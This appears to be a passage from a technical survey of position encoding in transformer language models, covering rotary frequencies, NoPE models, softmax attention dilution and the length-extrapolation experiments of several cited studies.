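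Xinyi Wu and colleagues tested the formula on sequences of 4,096 numbers divided into blocks. Each block had a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number was its block's value plus random noise. A small network with two attention layers had to output the number 16 places back. As the block length $B$ grew from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in the second layer fell. The best-fitting curve was $3.02/B$, compared with the predicted $\pi/B$, or about $3.14/B$.

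This is close, and it also supports the requirement that a pair's range cover the whole width. Without that requirement, the average contrast for these blocks would be highest at $2\pi/B$. The connection to the task is less clear, though. The target was always 16 places back, so a network that copied it exactly would not need lower frequencies for longer blocks. Training lasted only 200 steps, and the network may have learned to estimate the block's hidden value by averaging many of its members. The law would then describe that averaging rather than retrieval from an exact place.

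A second experiment used artificially generated school maths problems. Relevant information was spread over greater distances in problems with ten operations than in those with two, and transformers trained on the longer problems used lower frequencies. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but the experiment does not test the constant.

After its context is extended, a model seems to keep using the same rotary pairs at their new rotation speeds. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) located the pair with the largest key norm in each head. In Llama 2, the average index of that pair was 53.5 before extension with YaRN and 51.9 after.

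### Does language stretch?

Stretching should therefore suit ordinary text if dependencies in longer documents are enlarged versions of those in shorter ones. To check this, Xinyi Wu and colleagues measured the mutual information between tokens at different distances in a large training corpus, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. They repeated the measurement with vocabularies of different sizes. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, so each unit of distance covers more text. The curves had similar shapes, from which the researchers conclude that language looks approximately the same across scales.

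This evidence is indirect, because changing the unit is not the same as reading a longer document. The measurement doesn't show that a fact needed in a book four times as long lies four times as far back. Some dependencies clearly don't scale with length, since an adjective stays next to its noun however long the book is. This may be why YaRN does better than uniform interpolation. It stretches the slow pairs, which cover long ranges, and preserves the resolution of the fast ones.

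Stretching fails when the relevant distance does not grow with the input. Xinyi Wu and colleagues trained a small network on lists of eight item–label pairs followed by a query, where the correct label always belonged to the fifth pair. The network could have learned to attend either to the middle of the list or to a fixed distance back. On lists of 16 pairs, it attended to the same distance back as in training. With twofold interpolation, its attention moved to the middle. Interpolation would therefore help if the answer were in the middle and hurt if it were at the original distance.

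Arithmetic is a more practical example. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B long strings of unrelated sums, products and quotients with numbers of up to five digits. Adding more problems makes the input longer but leaves the distances within each problem unchanged. The unmodified model did well up to its training length of 4,096 tokens and failed beyond it. With position interpolation, it answered some problems at greater lengths, but accuracy fell throughout the input, including where the unmodified model had done well. At 16,000 tokens, the perplexity of the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing digits at random. Overall perplexity was still lower than without interpolation, so here too it did not reveal the failure.

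The test applied interpolation without the further training that Chen's models received, and it did not include YaRN. Further training and YaRN might each reduce the loss. But further training cannot restore the contrast that a uniformly slowed pair has lost at short distances, so the model would have to rely on faster pairs.

### What the slow pairs carry

Researchers disagree about what the slow pairs do. Barbero and colleagues suspect that they carry content in Gemma 7B, because a slow rotation disturbs a content match least. Some heads combine them with the fast pairs that pick out positions. One head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. It seems to use fast pairs to check the previous position and a band of slow pairs to find the marker.

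If slow pairs only match content, a model should not need to rotate them. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained versions of Gemma 2B with the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441, and barely changed on a second dataset, from 6.443 to 6.442. These differences are small, and leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also lowered perplexity on Wikipedia, to 4.459. The tests used the training length of 8,000 tokens, so they don't show whether unrotated pairs help on longer inputs.

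Xinyi Wu and colleagues reply that a pair that reacts weakly to position still carries positional information, but more coarsely. By the frequency formula, the slowest quarter of Gemma's pairs rotate by 0.9 to 8 radians over 8,000 tokens, so they are far from constant. Models trained without this rotation do equally well, but that doesn't show that a model trained with it ignores it.

Oka and colleagues switched off the rotation of the slowest pairs in trained models and measured perplexity on 4,096-token texts. The number in brackets is the angle in radians, calculated from each model's base, that the fastest of these pairs would have turned over the whole text.

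| Model | All pairs rotated | Slowest 10% unrotated | Slowest 25% unrotated | Slowest 50% unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.54 | 2.58 (1.0) | >100 (4.1) | >100 (41) |
| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 (1.0) | 81.66 (4.1) | >100 (41) |
| Llama 3 | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.03) | 2.29 (0.2) | 84.50 (5.8) |
| Qwen3 | 6.22 | 6.22 (0.02) | 6.22 (0.1) | 7.46 (4.1) |
| Phi-3 | 2.84 | 46.11 (0.02) | 46.36 (0.1) | >100 (4.1) |

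In the first four models, the damage depends on how far the pairs would have turned. Removing a rotation of less than about a radian does little harm, while removing one of several radians usually ruins the model. Oka and colleagues infer that the slowest pairs contribute little positional information. For Llama 3 and Qwen3, however, switching off the slowest quarter barely changes any angle at this length, so the test provides little evidence about what these pairs do over 100,000 tokens. Phi-3's result is hard to explain. Oka and colleagues suggest that its sparse attention makes it depend on slow pairs, but a change of 0.02 radians should hardly affect any model, and a fault in the implementation seems at least as likely.

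The position of the dominant pair gives some support to Barbero's view. A dependency cannot be wider than the training length, so by the $\pi/W$ rule no model should need a pair that rotates less than half a turn (3.1 radians) over that length. Oka's average indices imply smaller angles for the pairs with the largest key norms: about 1.9 radians in Llama 2 and Gemma, 1.1 in Llama 3 and 0.7 in Qwen3. Only Phi-3, at 3.0, comes close. Pairs this slow measure distance less sharply than the faster pairs available, which makes sense if their main use is to match content. But a rotation of 1.9 radians is enough to turn a perfect match nearby into a slightly negative one at the far end of the training length, so even these pairs cannot match content independently of distance.

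## Models with no explicit position encoding

NoPE models do not rotate queries or keys, so they have no untrained rotation angles. They still fail on long inputs because they infer position implicitly, and the signals they use for this also go outside the range seen in training.

### Position from the causal mask

The causal mask lets each token attend to a different number of tokens, and a head can turn that number into a signal. Suppose all of a head's attention scores are equal, so that the token at position $n$ gives each of the $n$ visible tokens a weight of $1/n$. If one coordinate of the value vectors is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, the head's output in that coordinate is

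$$o_n=\frac{1}{n}\,(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac{1}{n}.$$

Later layers can compute $n$ from this, and can compare two tokens' indices to get their distance.

The signal becomes less precise further into the text. Its values at positions $n$ and $n+1$ differ by $1/(n(n+1))$, which is 0.009 at position 10 and 0.000001 at position 1,000. In bfloat16, a number format common in model training, many neighbouring positions after the first 256 round to the same value.

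The construction also needs a recognisable first token, such as a beginning-of-text marker. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that a NoPE transformer cannot distinguish positions in a text of identical tokens. Every head spreads its weight evenly, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. In ordinary text without a marker, the length of the averaged value vector can indicate position instead. If the value vectors are unrelated and centred on zero, the average of $n$ of them is about $1/\sqrt n$ as long as a single one.

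### What probes found

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that trained models acquire information about token positions. Their NoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.10 on 1,024-token texts, compared with 13.05 for learned absolute vectors, 12.93 for sinusoidal ones and 12.51 for ALiBi.

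They then trained a position probe on each layer. At the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could estimate positions, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned vectors. Its estimates were sharper near the start of the text than further on, as expected from the $1/n$ construction.

To test whether the model uses this information, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the target token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly the loss from assigning equal probability to all 50,000 possible tokens. This shows that the model depends on word order, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absolute index predicted by the probe.

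The researchers also trained models that have no causal mask and predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Perplexity was 147 without position encoding and about 4 with any of the three encodings. This supports their conjecture that the position signal comes from the causal mask.

A NoPE model can represent absolute positions and still attend by distance. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the attention patterns of trained models and found that NoPE's were most similar to those of models with T5's distance-based encoding and least similar to those of models with absolute position vectors or RoPE. According to Gelberg and colleagues, the paper also proves that one attention layer can recover a token's exact position and that later layers can use it to imitate either absolute or relative encodings.

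*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that NoPE can extrapolate somewhat better than explicit encodings. The next experiments show that NoPE can still extrapolate poorly.

### Position vectors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, examined what happens to the position signal on longer inputs. They took TinyLlama, a RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained versions of it with different encodings for another 50 billion tokens, at a training length of 2,048. They then ran each version on about 32,000 texts and, as Song and Zhong had done, averaged the hidden states at every position:

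$$p_{l,t}=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}h^{(s)}_{l,t}.$$

Here $h^{(s)}_{l,t}$ is the output of layer $l$ at position $t$ in text $s$. Averaging over texts cancels most of the content, since the texts share only their positions. The average $p_{l,t}$ is the position vector, and the rest of the hidden state is the content part.

After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly across all positions. Dong and colleagues suspected that later tokens derive their positions from the first tokens, so they removed different parts of the first tokens inside the attention layers.

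Removing the position vectors of the first four tokens raised the NoPE model's perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000. It also changed the position vectors of tokens after the 256th, whose average cosine similarity to the originals was −0.18. Removing the content part of the same four tokens raised perplexity only to 8.20 and left the later position vectors almost unchanged. Removing the position vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity to 13.36.

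The rise in perplexity alone would be weak evidence for anchoring, because interfering with the first tokens can also disrupt the attention sink. The change in later position vectors is more specific evidence, and we would expect it if the model measures position by the first tokens' shrinking share of attention.

### Past 2,048 tokens

On longer inputs, the NoPE model failed as badly as the RoPE model. Its perplexity on books was 11.92 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Beyond 2,048 tokens, its position vectors quickly became unlike any from training, and the attention sink largely disappeared.

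Two of the six versions remained stable up to 8,192 tokens, and in both the position vectors stayed close to trained ones. One was a NoPE model in which each token attended only to the latest 80 tokens. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so information from the first token can travel at most about 1,760 tokens. All later tokens have the same position vector, which already occurred in training. With a window of 512 tokens, information from the first token can travel more than 11,000 tokens, so the vectors keep changing beyond the training length. The perplexity of the model with this window rose to 714 at 4,096 tokens.

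The other stable version combined the 512-token window with RoPE. It probably had less need to count from the start of the text, because RoPE already supplied the order of nearby tokens.

Attention dilution and unfamiliar positions are closely linked in a NoPE model. If the first token scores $s$ points above all others, which tie, its weight at position $n$ is

$$a_n=\frac{e^s}{e^s+n-1}.$$

The attention weight on the first token falls as the input grows, and the model uses this to track position. On inputs longer than those in training, the weight falls below the range the model was trained on.

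Multiplying all attention scores by a factor $\lambda>1$ raises the weight again. In this simplified head, position $n$ then gets the weight that originally belonged to the position $n'$ for which

$$n'-1=(n-1)\,e^{-(\lambda-1)s}.$$

Sharpening the softmax therefore compresses positions, much like position interpolation in a RoPE model. Jie Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of scaling for NoPE models in 2024, and Dong and colleagues measured its effect on the position vectors. With $\lambda=1.2$, the vectors of a 4,096-token input matched those of original positions about 2.56 times closer to the start. With $\lambda=1.3$ and 8,192 tokens, the ratio was 4.30. The formula gives these ratios when the score advantage $s$ is 4.7 and 4.9, respectively, so the simplified head describes both results well with nearly the same $s$.

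Scaling only the scores of the first few tokens gave similar ratios, 2.38 and 4.10. This again suggests that the position signal comes from the first tokens, although perplexity was higher than when all scores were scaled.

### Replacing the position vectors

Dong and colleagues also changed the position vectors. At the fourth layer, they replaced each token's position vector with one from a stretched version of the trained sequence, multiplied by a constant slightly above one. The first four tokens kept their original vectors. The table shows perplexity on books.

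| NoPE model | 2K tokens | 4K | 6K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.92 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| Scores multiplied by 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | 54.26 | >1,000 |
| Scores multiplied by 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 51.50 | 46.59 |
| Vectors stretched 2 times | 13.54 | 15.58 | – | – |
| Vectors stretched 5 times | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |

This intervention changes only the position component of one layer's output, and it lowers perplexity at 4,096 tokens from over 1,000 to 15.58. Unfamiliar position vectors must therefore cause most of the collapse at that length.

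The repair gets worse as the input grows. Dong and colleagues say this happens because the stretching weakens from layer to layer, which makes sense because later layers still attend to the longer input and form new position signals from it. The researchers chose the settings by perplexity and did not test retrieval.

### Mixing layers with and without encoding

Many recent designs use RoPE in some layers and no position encoding (NoPE) in others. Typically, the RoPE layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the distances they handle stay within the trained range. The NoPE layers attend to the whole input and have no rotation angles that could fall outside the range used in training.

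Puvvada and colleagues' 2025 paper on SWAN-GPT, one such mixture, found that mixed models represent position differently from pure NoPE models. According to Dawes and colleagues, the paper reports that probes could predict a token's absolute position in pure NoPE models but not in mixed ones. The mixed models could still hold other position information, such as distance, which Dawes and colleagues looked for.

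They start from the fact that neighbouring tokens in a windowed layer average over nearly the same tokens. If the weights are even and the values unrelated, the outputs of two tokens $d$ places apart have a cosine similarity of

$$c(d)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac dw\right)$$

for a window of $w$ tokens. In a layer without a window, the similarity between positions $i$ and $i-d$ is instead about $\sqrt{(i-d+1)/(i+1)}$. At a distance of 64, a 128-token window gives 0.50 everywhere in the text. Without a window, the similarity is 0.97 at position 1,000 and 0.9997 at position 100,000, too close to one to be of much use. A later NoPE layer can therefore recognise recent tokens by their similarity to the current one, at any input length, if earlier layers have windows.

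Models with up to 350 million parameters behaved much as this account predicts. Nearby hidden states were more similar than distant ones even before training. The attention scores of NoPE layers were not clearly higher for recent tokens at first, but became so early in training. Smaller windows produced a stronger similarity signal and a lower loss. Models with large windows trained very poorly when the windowed layers also lacked RoPE.

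These are correlations. Dawes and colleagues did not remove the similarity signal from a trained model or establish how much it contributes to performance on longer inputs. In the simplified calculation, the signal ends at the edge of the window, so it could help an attention head find recent tokens but not distinguish a token 10,000 places back from one 50,000 places back.

### How many layers or heads need position

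In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Xiaoran Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained mixtures with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4,096-token texts and checked key conclusions on a 3-billion-parameter model. For longer inputs, they restricted the RoPE heads to the latest 4,096 tokens and multiplied the NoPE heads' scores by $\log_{4096}n$, where $n$ is the input length. At 65,536 tokens this factor is 1.33, slightly more than the 1.28 that restored the target's weight in the earlier dilution example. The mixtures did considerably better on long inputs with these two changes than with a method that raises RoPE's base as the input grows.

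In models that combined both types of head within each layer, three RoPE heads for every NoPE head usually worked best, both within and beyond the training length. Xiaoran Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in a test where the model had to find a planted fact. NoPE heads had the fact among their 64 highest-scoring tokens more often than RoPE heads did, but they also spread their attention more widely. This spread increased as inputs grew, even when measured relative to the maximum possible at each length. The researchers conclude that NoPE heads find the rough location of distant information, while RoPE heads focus attention more narrowly and reduce noise.

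Adding random noise to the RoPE heads also damaged performance more than adding it to the NoPE heads. That experiment used 4,096-token inputs, where RoPE heads could still attend to everything, so it is weak evidence about what each type of head contributes on longer inputs.

Other mixtures replace the windowed layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of storing every key and value. In the versions tested, learned gates make older information fade from the summary, which gives the model information about recency without RoPE. Models with 128-token windows extrapolated better from a training length of 4,096 tokens, but models with linear attention did better after further training on 32,768-token texts.

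During this further training, the window models improved mostly on short contexts. Their windowed layers changed much more than their NoPE layers, although a fixed window prevents the windowed layers from using distant text directly. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens during this training improved results on long inputs. So a design that extrapolates well without further training is not necessarily the best starting point for training on longer texts.

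### Removing RoPE after training

Gelberg and colleagues, from Sakana AI and the University of Oxford, use position encoding only for the first part of training. They found that NoPE models learn more slowly than RoPE models. Early in training, token vectors are nearly alike, so a NoPE head attends almost evenly across tokens and gets only a weak gradient towards useful patterns such as attending to the previous token. RoPE makes these patterns easier to learn from the start.

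DroPE trains a model with RoPE, removes the rotation from every layer, and then continues training at the original length. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and then 2 billion without, matched the perplexity of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens. It also had better perplexity than a model that never used RoPE.

The next table shows how often these models succeeded at three retrieval tasks from RULER at twice the training length. The models had to retrieve facts under several keys, a fact under one of several keys, and all the facts under one key.

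| Model | Several keys requested | One of several keys | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| RoPE with a higher base | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Windowed RoPE mixed with NoPE | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

DroPE scores highest in every column, but with 500 trials per task, its lead over NoPE in the last column is within sampling error. It also fails more than half of the trials in every task, even though the inputs are only twice the training length.

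Gelberg and colleagues then applied DroPE to models that were already trained. For SmolLM, which has 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048, the average score over four long-input tasks and one retrieval test was 30.5 with DroPE and 19.9 with YaRN. For Llama 2 7B, the average score over three tasks was 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with a higher RoPE base and 20.0 without modification. Some of the advantage may come from additional training, because the DroPE models received between 20 and 120 billion tokens of further training, while the RoPE models were extended without any.

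DroPE's results also appear to conflict with Dong's. Dong produced a NoPE model in essentially the same way, by continuing to train a RoPE model without rotation, yet its perplexity exceeded 1,000 at twice the training length. The SmolLM version of DroPE normalised queries and keys, which limits the size of attention scores and may have helped. Normalisation cannot explain the whole difference, because the half-billion-parameter DroPE model did not use it.

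### What recent open models use

Open models have not converged on one method. The table gives examples from Li's survey, which covers models disclosed by August 2026.

| Model | Position mechanism |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RoPE with a base of 500,000 |
| Qwen3.6 | Partial rotation in full-attention layers, mixed with linear attention |
| GLM-5 | RoPE on 64 coordinates of each query and key, none on the other 192 |
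| LongCat-Flash | RoPE on 64 coordinates, none on the other 128 |
| Kimi K3 | No explicit encoding, mixed with linear attention |

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the largest of these tests of NoPE. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of that uses no position embeddings in any layer. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and the other 24 attend to the whole input.

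The linear layers still process tokens in order, and their gates let older information fade. The SGLang team, which develops software for running language models, describes this recurrence as the model's implicit source of position. K3 is therefore closer to the mixed designs above than to the pure NoPE models that Haviv and Dong studied.

K3 accepts a million tokens, but this is not evidence that NoPE extrapolates that far. Li reports that Moonshot presents the design as a way to continue training up to a million tokens without rescaling RoPE, so the benefit is simpler training on long texts.

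Moonshot's published comparisons give only limited information about the effect of position encoding. In the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), the company claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, but attributes the gain to new architecture, training methods and data combined. *Kimi Linear*, the report on the smaller design that K3 builds on, reports that its architecture outperforms full attention on both short and long contexts, but this also compares whole architectures. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the K3 report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of attention sinks.

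Moonshot has since changed the layers that attended to the whole input. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026, a learned component selects at most 2,048 tokens for each query, and the 24 layers attend only to those tokens, as Raschka describes. This limits dilution because the number of competing tokens no longer grows with the input. Selection becomes the harder step, since the component may have to find the right 2,048 tokens among a million.

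## Small models trained at 8K tokens and tested up to 512K

Choosing a fixed number of tokens for each query, as K3.1 Pro does, limits attention dilution, but some models that do this still fail soon after their training length. Xinying Hu and colleagues investigated why in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026). They trained models with 345 million parameters on inputs of 8K tokens (8,192) and tested them on up to 512K. They compared different position encodings within the same architecture, and different architectures with the same encoding. They identify three causes of failure: position signals that do not carry over to longer inputs, attention dilution, and a failure to rank the right passage above the others.

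### The models

Full attention compares each query with every earlier token. The other three architectures divide the input into blocks, compute a short summary of each block, and use the summaries to select the blocks whose individual tokens each query attends to.

Xiang Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced HiLS in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*. HiLS divides the input into blocks of 63 ordinary tokens and a landmark, an extra token that the model uses to summarise the block. A query attends to the 32 blocks with the highest scores and to the latest 512 tokens. The block scores also determine how much weight each selected block gets, so training on next-token prediction improves the scores directly.

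In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) compress each block into a single key and value. The attention weights on these compressed keys determine which blocks the query attends to in full. Learned gates combine the results from the compressed blocks, the selected blocks and a window of recent tokens. The number of selected blocks is fixed, as in HiLS, but the block scores do not affect the attention weights within the selected blocks.

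*DashAttention*, by Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), scores blocks with entmax, an alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring blocks a weight of exactly zero. The number of selected blocks therefore varies between queries and can grow as the input gets longer.

HoPE is a form of partial rotation that Yuhan Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) proposed in *HoPE*. The original version rotates only the pairs that complete at least one turn within the training length. Xinying Hu's models rotate only pairs with periods of up to 4,096 tokens, so each rotating pair completes at least two turns, the same minimum that worked better for RoPE-ID. By the frequency formula, 23 of the 32 pairs in each head rotate.

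Each table cell gives three RULER scores, in percent, for retrieving one planted fact, retrieving two facts by their keys, and tracing a chain of variables. An answer counts as correct if the model predicts each of its tokens when given the correct preceding tokens. Each score comes from 100 examples, so differences of a few points may be noise.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
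| HiLS, HoPE | 100 / 91 / 73 | 100 / 85 / 65 | 100 / 89 / 67 | 100 / 88 / 69 | 99 / 91 / 52 |
| HiLS, T5 biases | 100 / 95 / 81 | 100 / 90 / 73 | 99 / 88 / 59 | 97 / 64 / 35 | 96 / 66 / 27 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 99 / 91 / 77 | 92 / 66 / 43 | 44 / 16 / 6 | 3 / 0 / 0 | all 0 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 100 / 65 / 53 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| Full attention, HoPE | 100 / 99 / 54 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 75 / 4 / 5 | all 0 | all 0 |
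| Native sparse, HoPE | 89 / 58 / 33 | 61 / 24 / 3 | 25 / 10 / 5 | 9 / 2 / 0 | all 0 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 85 / 45 / 40 | 71 / 18 / 13 | 13 / 1 / 7 | all 0 | all 0 |

HiLS with HoPE still finds 99% of single facts at 512K tokens, 64 times its training length. In Xiang Hu's own earlier tests, the same design found 96% at 4 million tokens. Those tests compared it with native sparse attention and DashAttention, but the architectures were hard to compare because the other two used RoPE. Native sparse attention found 49% of single facts at 8K tokens with RoPE, compared with 89% with HoPE in the newer study.

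### Unfamiliar angles

HiLS with RoPE drops from 100% accuracy in retrieving single facts at 8K to zero at 16K. To test whether unfamiliar angles cause this drop, Xinying Hu and colleagues applied YaRN, which further slows the slow-rotating pairs, without more training. Single-fact retrieval rose from zero to 100% at 16K, 81% at 64K and 71% at 128K. In a full-attention model with RoPE, it rose from zero to 99%, 74% and 44% at the same lengths. Accuracy on variable chains recovered much less, with HiLS scoring 20% at 16K and 2% at 128K.

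YaRN also sharpens the softmax, so the recovery could partly come from reduced dilution. This is unlikely to matter much at 16K, where YaRN multiplies the scores by only about 1.14 and full attention with HoPE finds 99% of single facts without any sharpening. Unfamiliar angles must therefore cause most of the collapse at 16K. The two effects are harder to separate at 128K, where YaRN multiplies the scores by 1.63.

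Yuhan Chen and colleagues had traced this kind of failure to particular rotary pairs. They trained models with 125 million parameters on 512-token texts, then gave them inputs consisting of one repeated token, so that only position could change the attention scores. Early in training, the pairs that complete between half a turn and a full turn within the training length had the most influence on how scores varied with distance. On 1,024-token inputs, these pairs rotated to angles not seen in training and pushed the first layer's scores outside their usual range. The attention patterns of later layers then broke down. Pairs that rotate even more slowly contributed a nearly constant amount, so the researchers suspect that these pairs carry content.

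HoPE also helps HiLS within the training length, where it scores 91% on the two-fact task, compared with 65% for RoPE. A likely reason is that the nine pairs HoPE leaves unrotated give the same content match at every distance, whereas with RoPE they would turn by between 1 and 11 radians over 8K tokens. Xiang Hu and colleagues instead suggest that RoPE distorts the block summaries, because a summary averages keys that RoPE has rotated by different angles. This is less likely, because those nine pairs would turn by less than 0.1 radians across a 64-token block, so averaging hardly distorts them. The fast pairs, which averaging does distort, still rotate under HoPE.

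### Positional overfitting

The NoPE version of HiLS has no angles, but its single-fact score falls to 44% at 32K and 3% at 128K. Xinying Hu and colleagues attribute this to positional overfitting, in which a model learns to rely on position patterns that hold only within its training length.

They trained a position probe on each of the model's 16 layers and measured how much better it did than always guessing the same position, which is wrong by 2,016 tokens on average:

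$$D=\frac{100}{16}\sum_{\ell=0}^{15}\left(1-\frac{\text{error}_\ell}{2016}\right).$$

A score of 100 would mean perfect probes and zero would mean useless ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, $D$ rose from 40.3 to 47.5 in the NoPE model. With this extra training, the model's average score on the three tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at its training length of 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K, 16 times that length. With HoPE, $D$ stayed between 14 and 15.

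The link between the two changes is only a correlation, and the T5 version makes it look weaker. Its $D$ rose from 33.4 to 36.7, much closer to NoPE than to HoPE, yet it still finds 96% of single facts at 512K. Middle-layer probes fitted within 8K and applied to 32K inputs worked up to about 16K and then got worse, in both the T5 and NoPE models, but the T5 model's single-fact score at 32K was still 99%. A model can therefore retrieve well even when its position signal changes past the training length. T5's distance biases may make it less dependent on that signal.

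Removing or replacing the signal in the NoPE model would be a better test. Dong and colleagues did this in a different NoPE model by replacing the position vectors, which prevented most of the rise in perplexity at twice the training length.

It is also uncertain how soon NoPE fails. Xiang Hu's version of the same model found 68% of single facts at 32K and 22% at 128K, while Xinying Hu's found 44% and 3%. Both versions had 345 million parameters and the same training length, so the differences may come from details of the training run.

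### Why softmax dilutes

Even with HoPE, full attention fails by 64K. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that softmax attention must eventually dilute if its scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta=M-m$. A token's weight has a numerator of at most $e^M$ and a denominator of at least $ne^m$ for $n$ tokens. With the opposite limits for the lower bound, this gives

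$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le\alpha\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, every weight must shrink towards zero, including that of the best match. The theorem extends this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary, because their layers are continuous functions and cannot produce arbitrarily large scores. The peak weight of Singh's copying head fell as strings grew longer, which is a small example of this effect.

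How soon a model will fail depends on the spread $\delta$, so the theorem does not determine it. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread in Gemma 2B's heads averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. A head with the average spread can give one token at most 7% of its attention weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.5% among 65,536. The head with the largest spread could still give one token 98% of its weight among 65,536 tokens if all the others had the lowest score.

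### Measuring and reversing dilution

To measure dilution in their models, Xinying Hu and colleagues used attention entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t a_t\ln a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$. Entropy is zero if one token gets all the weight and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. They took passages of ordinary text, added more of the preceding text to make them longer, and measured how much the entropy of the same final queries changed. The table gives the average absolute change from its value at 8K.

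| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, HoPE | 0.709 | 1.664 | 2.635 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 0.510 | 1.026 | 1.381 |
| Native sparse, HoPE | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.313 |
| HiLS, HoPE | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.201 |
| HiLS, T5 biases | 0.377 | 0.644 | 0.807 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 0.675 | 1.361 | 1.453 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 2.367 | 1.669 | 1.725 |

In the full-attention model, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 85 tokens at 8K and about 1,180 at 64K. The spread grew 14-fold while the input grew eightfold, which can happen when weight moves from a few high-scoring tokens to the many others.

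With HoPE, entropy changed little in the two architectures that select a fixed number of blocks. It changed more in DashAttention, although Huang and colleagues prove that DashAttention's block selection is "non-dispersive". Their theorem requires the number of selected blocks to grow no faster than $n^\beta$ for some $\beta$ below 1, where $n$ is the context length, and guarantees only that entropy grows more slowly than $\ln n$. If the number of tokens with nonzero attention weight grew as $n^{0.66}$, entropy could still rise by 1.4 between 8K and 64K tokens, about as much as was measured.

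The HiLS model with RoPE shows that a fixed number of blocks does not guarantee stable entropy either. The measure also does not distinguish rises in entropy from falls, so a large change could mean that attention narrowed to a few wrong tokens rather than becoming diluted.

The best evidence that dilution causes failures comes from an intervention on full attention with HoPE. For positions $p$ beyond 8,192, the researchers multiplied each query by

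$$1+0.1\ln\frac{p}{8192},$$

which is 1.21 at 64K. This sharpens the softmax without changing the rotation or the model's weights. It roughly halved the entropy change and restored much of the retrieval, as the next table shows for the same three tasks.

| Queries | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 99 / 92 / 17 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | all 0 |
| Scaled | 100 / 98 / 19 | 100 / 97 / 18 | 100 / 83 / 21 | 98 / 48 / 6 |

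At 64K, the model therefore still scored the right tokens highly enough to find them, but gave them too little weight. Performance on variable chains recovered only to 21%, compared with 54% at 8K. Something other than dilution may limit that task, or the relevant heads may need a different factor.

### How much to sharpen

The right factor depends on the head. In the earlier dilution examples, one token scores $g$ points above all others, which tie. If the input grows from the training length $n_0$ to $n$ tokens, that token keeps its weight only if the scores grow by a factor of

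$$\lambda\approx1+\frac1g\ln\frac n{n_0}.$$

With $g=10$, this matches the factor that Xinying Hu and colleagues used. A head with a lead of five points would need twice the increase. Sharpening also cannot help if a wrong token has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues note that making a trained model's softmax infinitely sharp can lower its accuracy for this reason.

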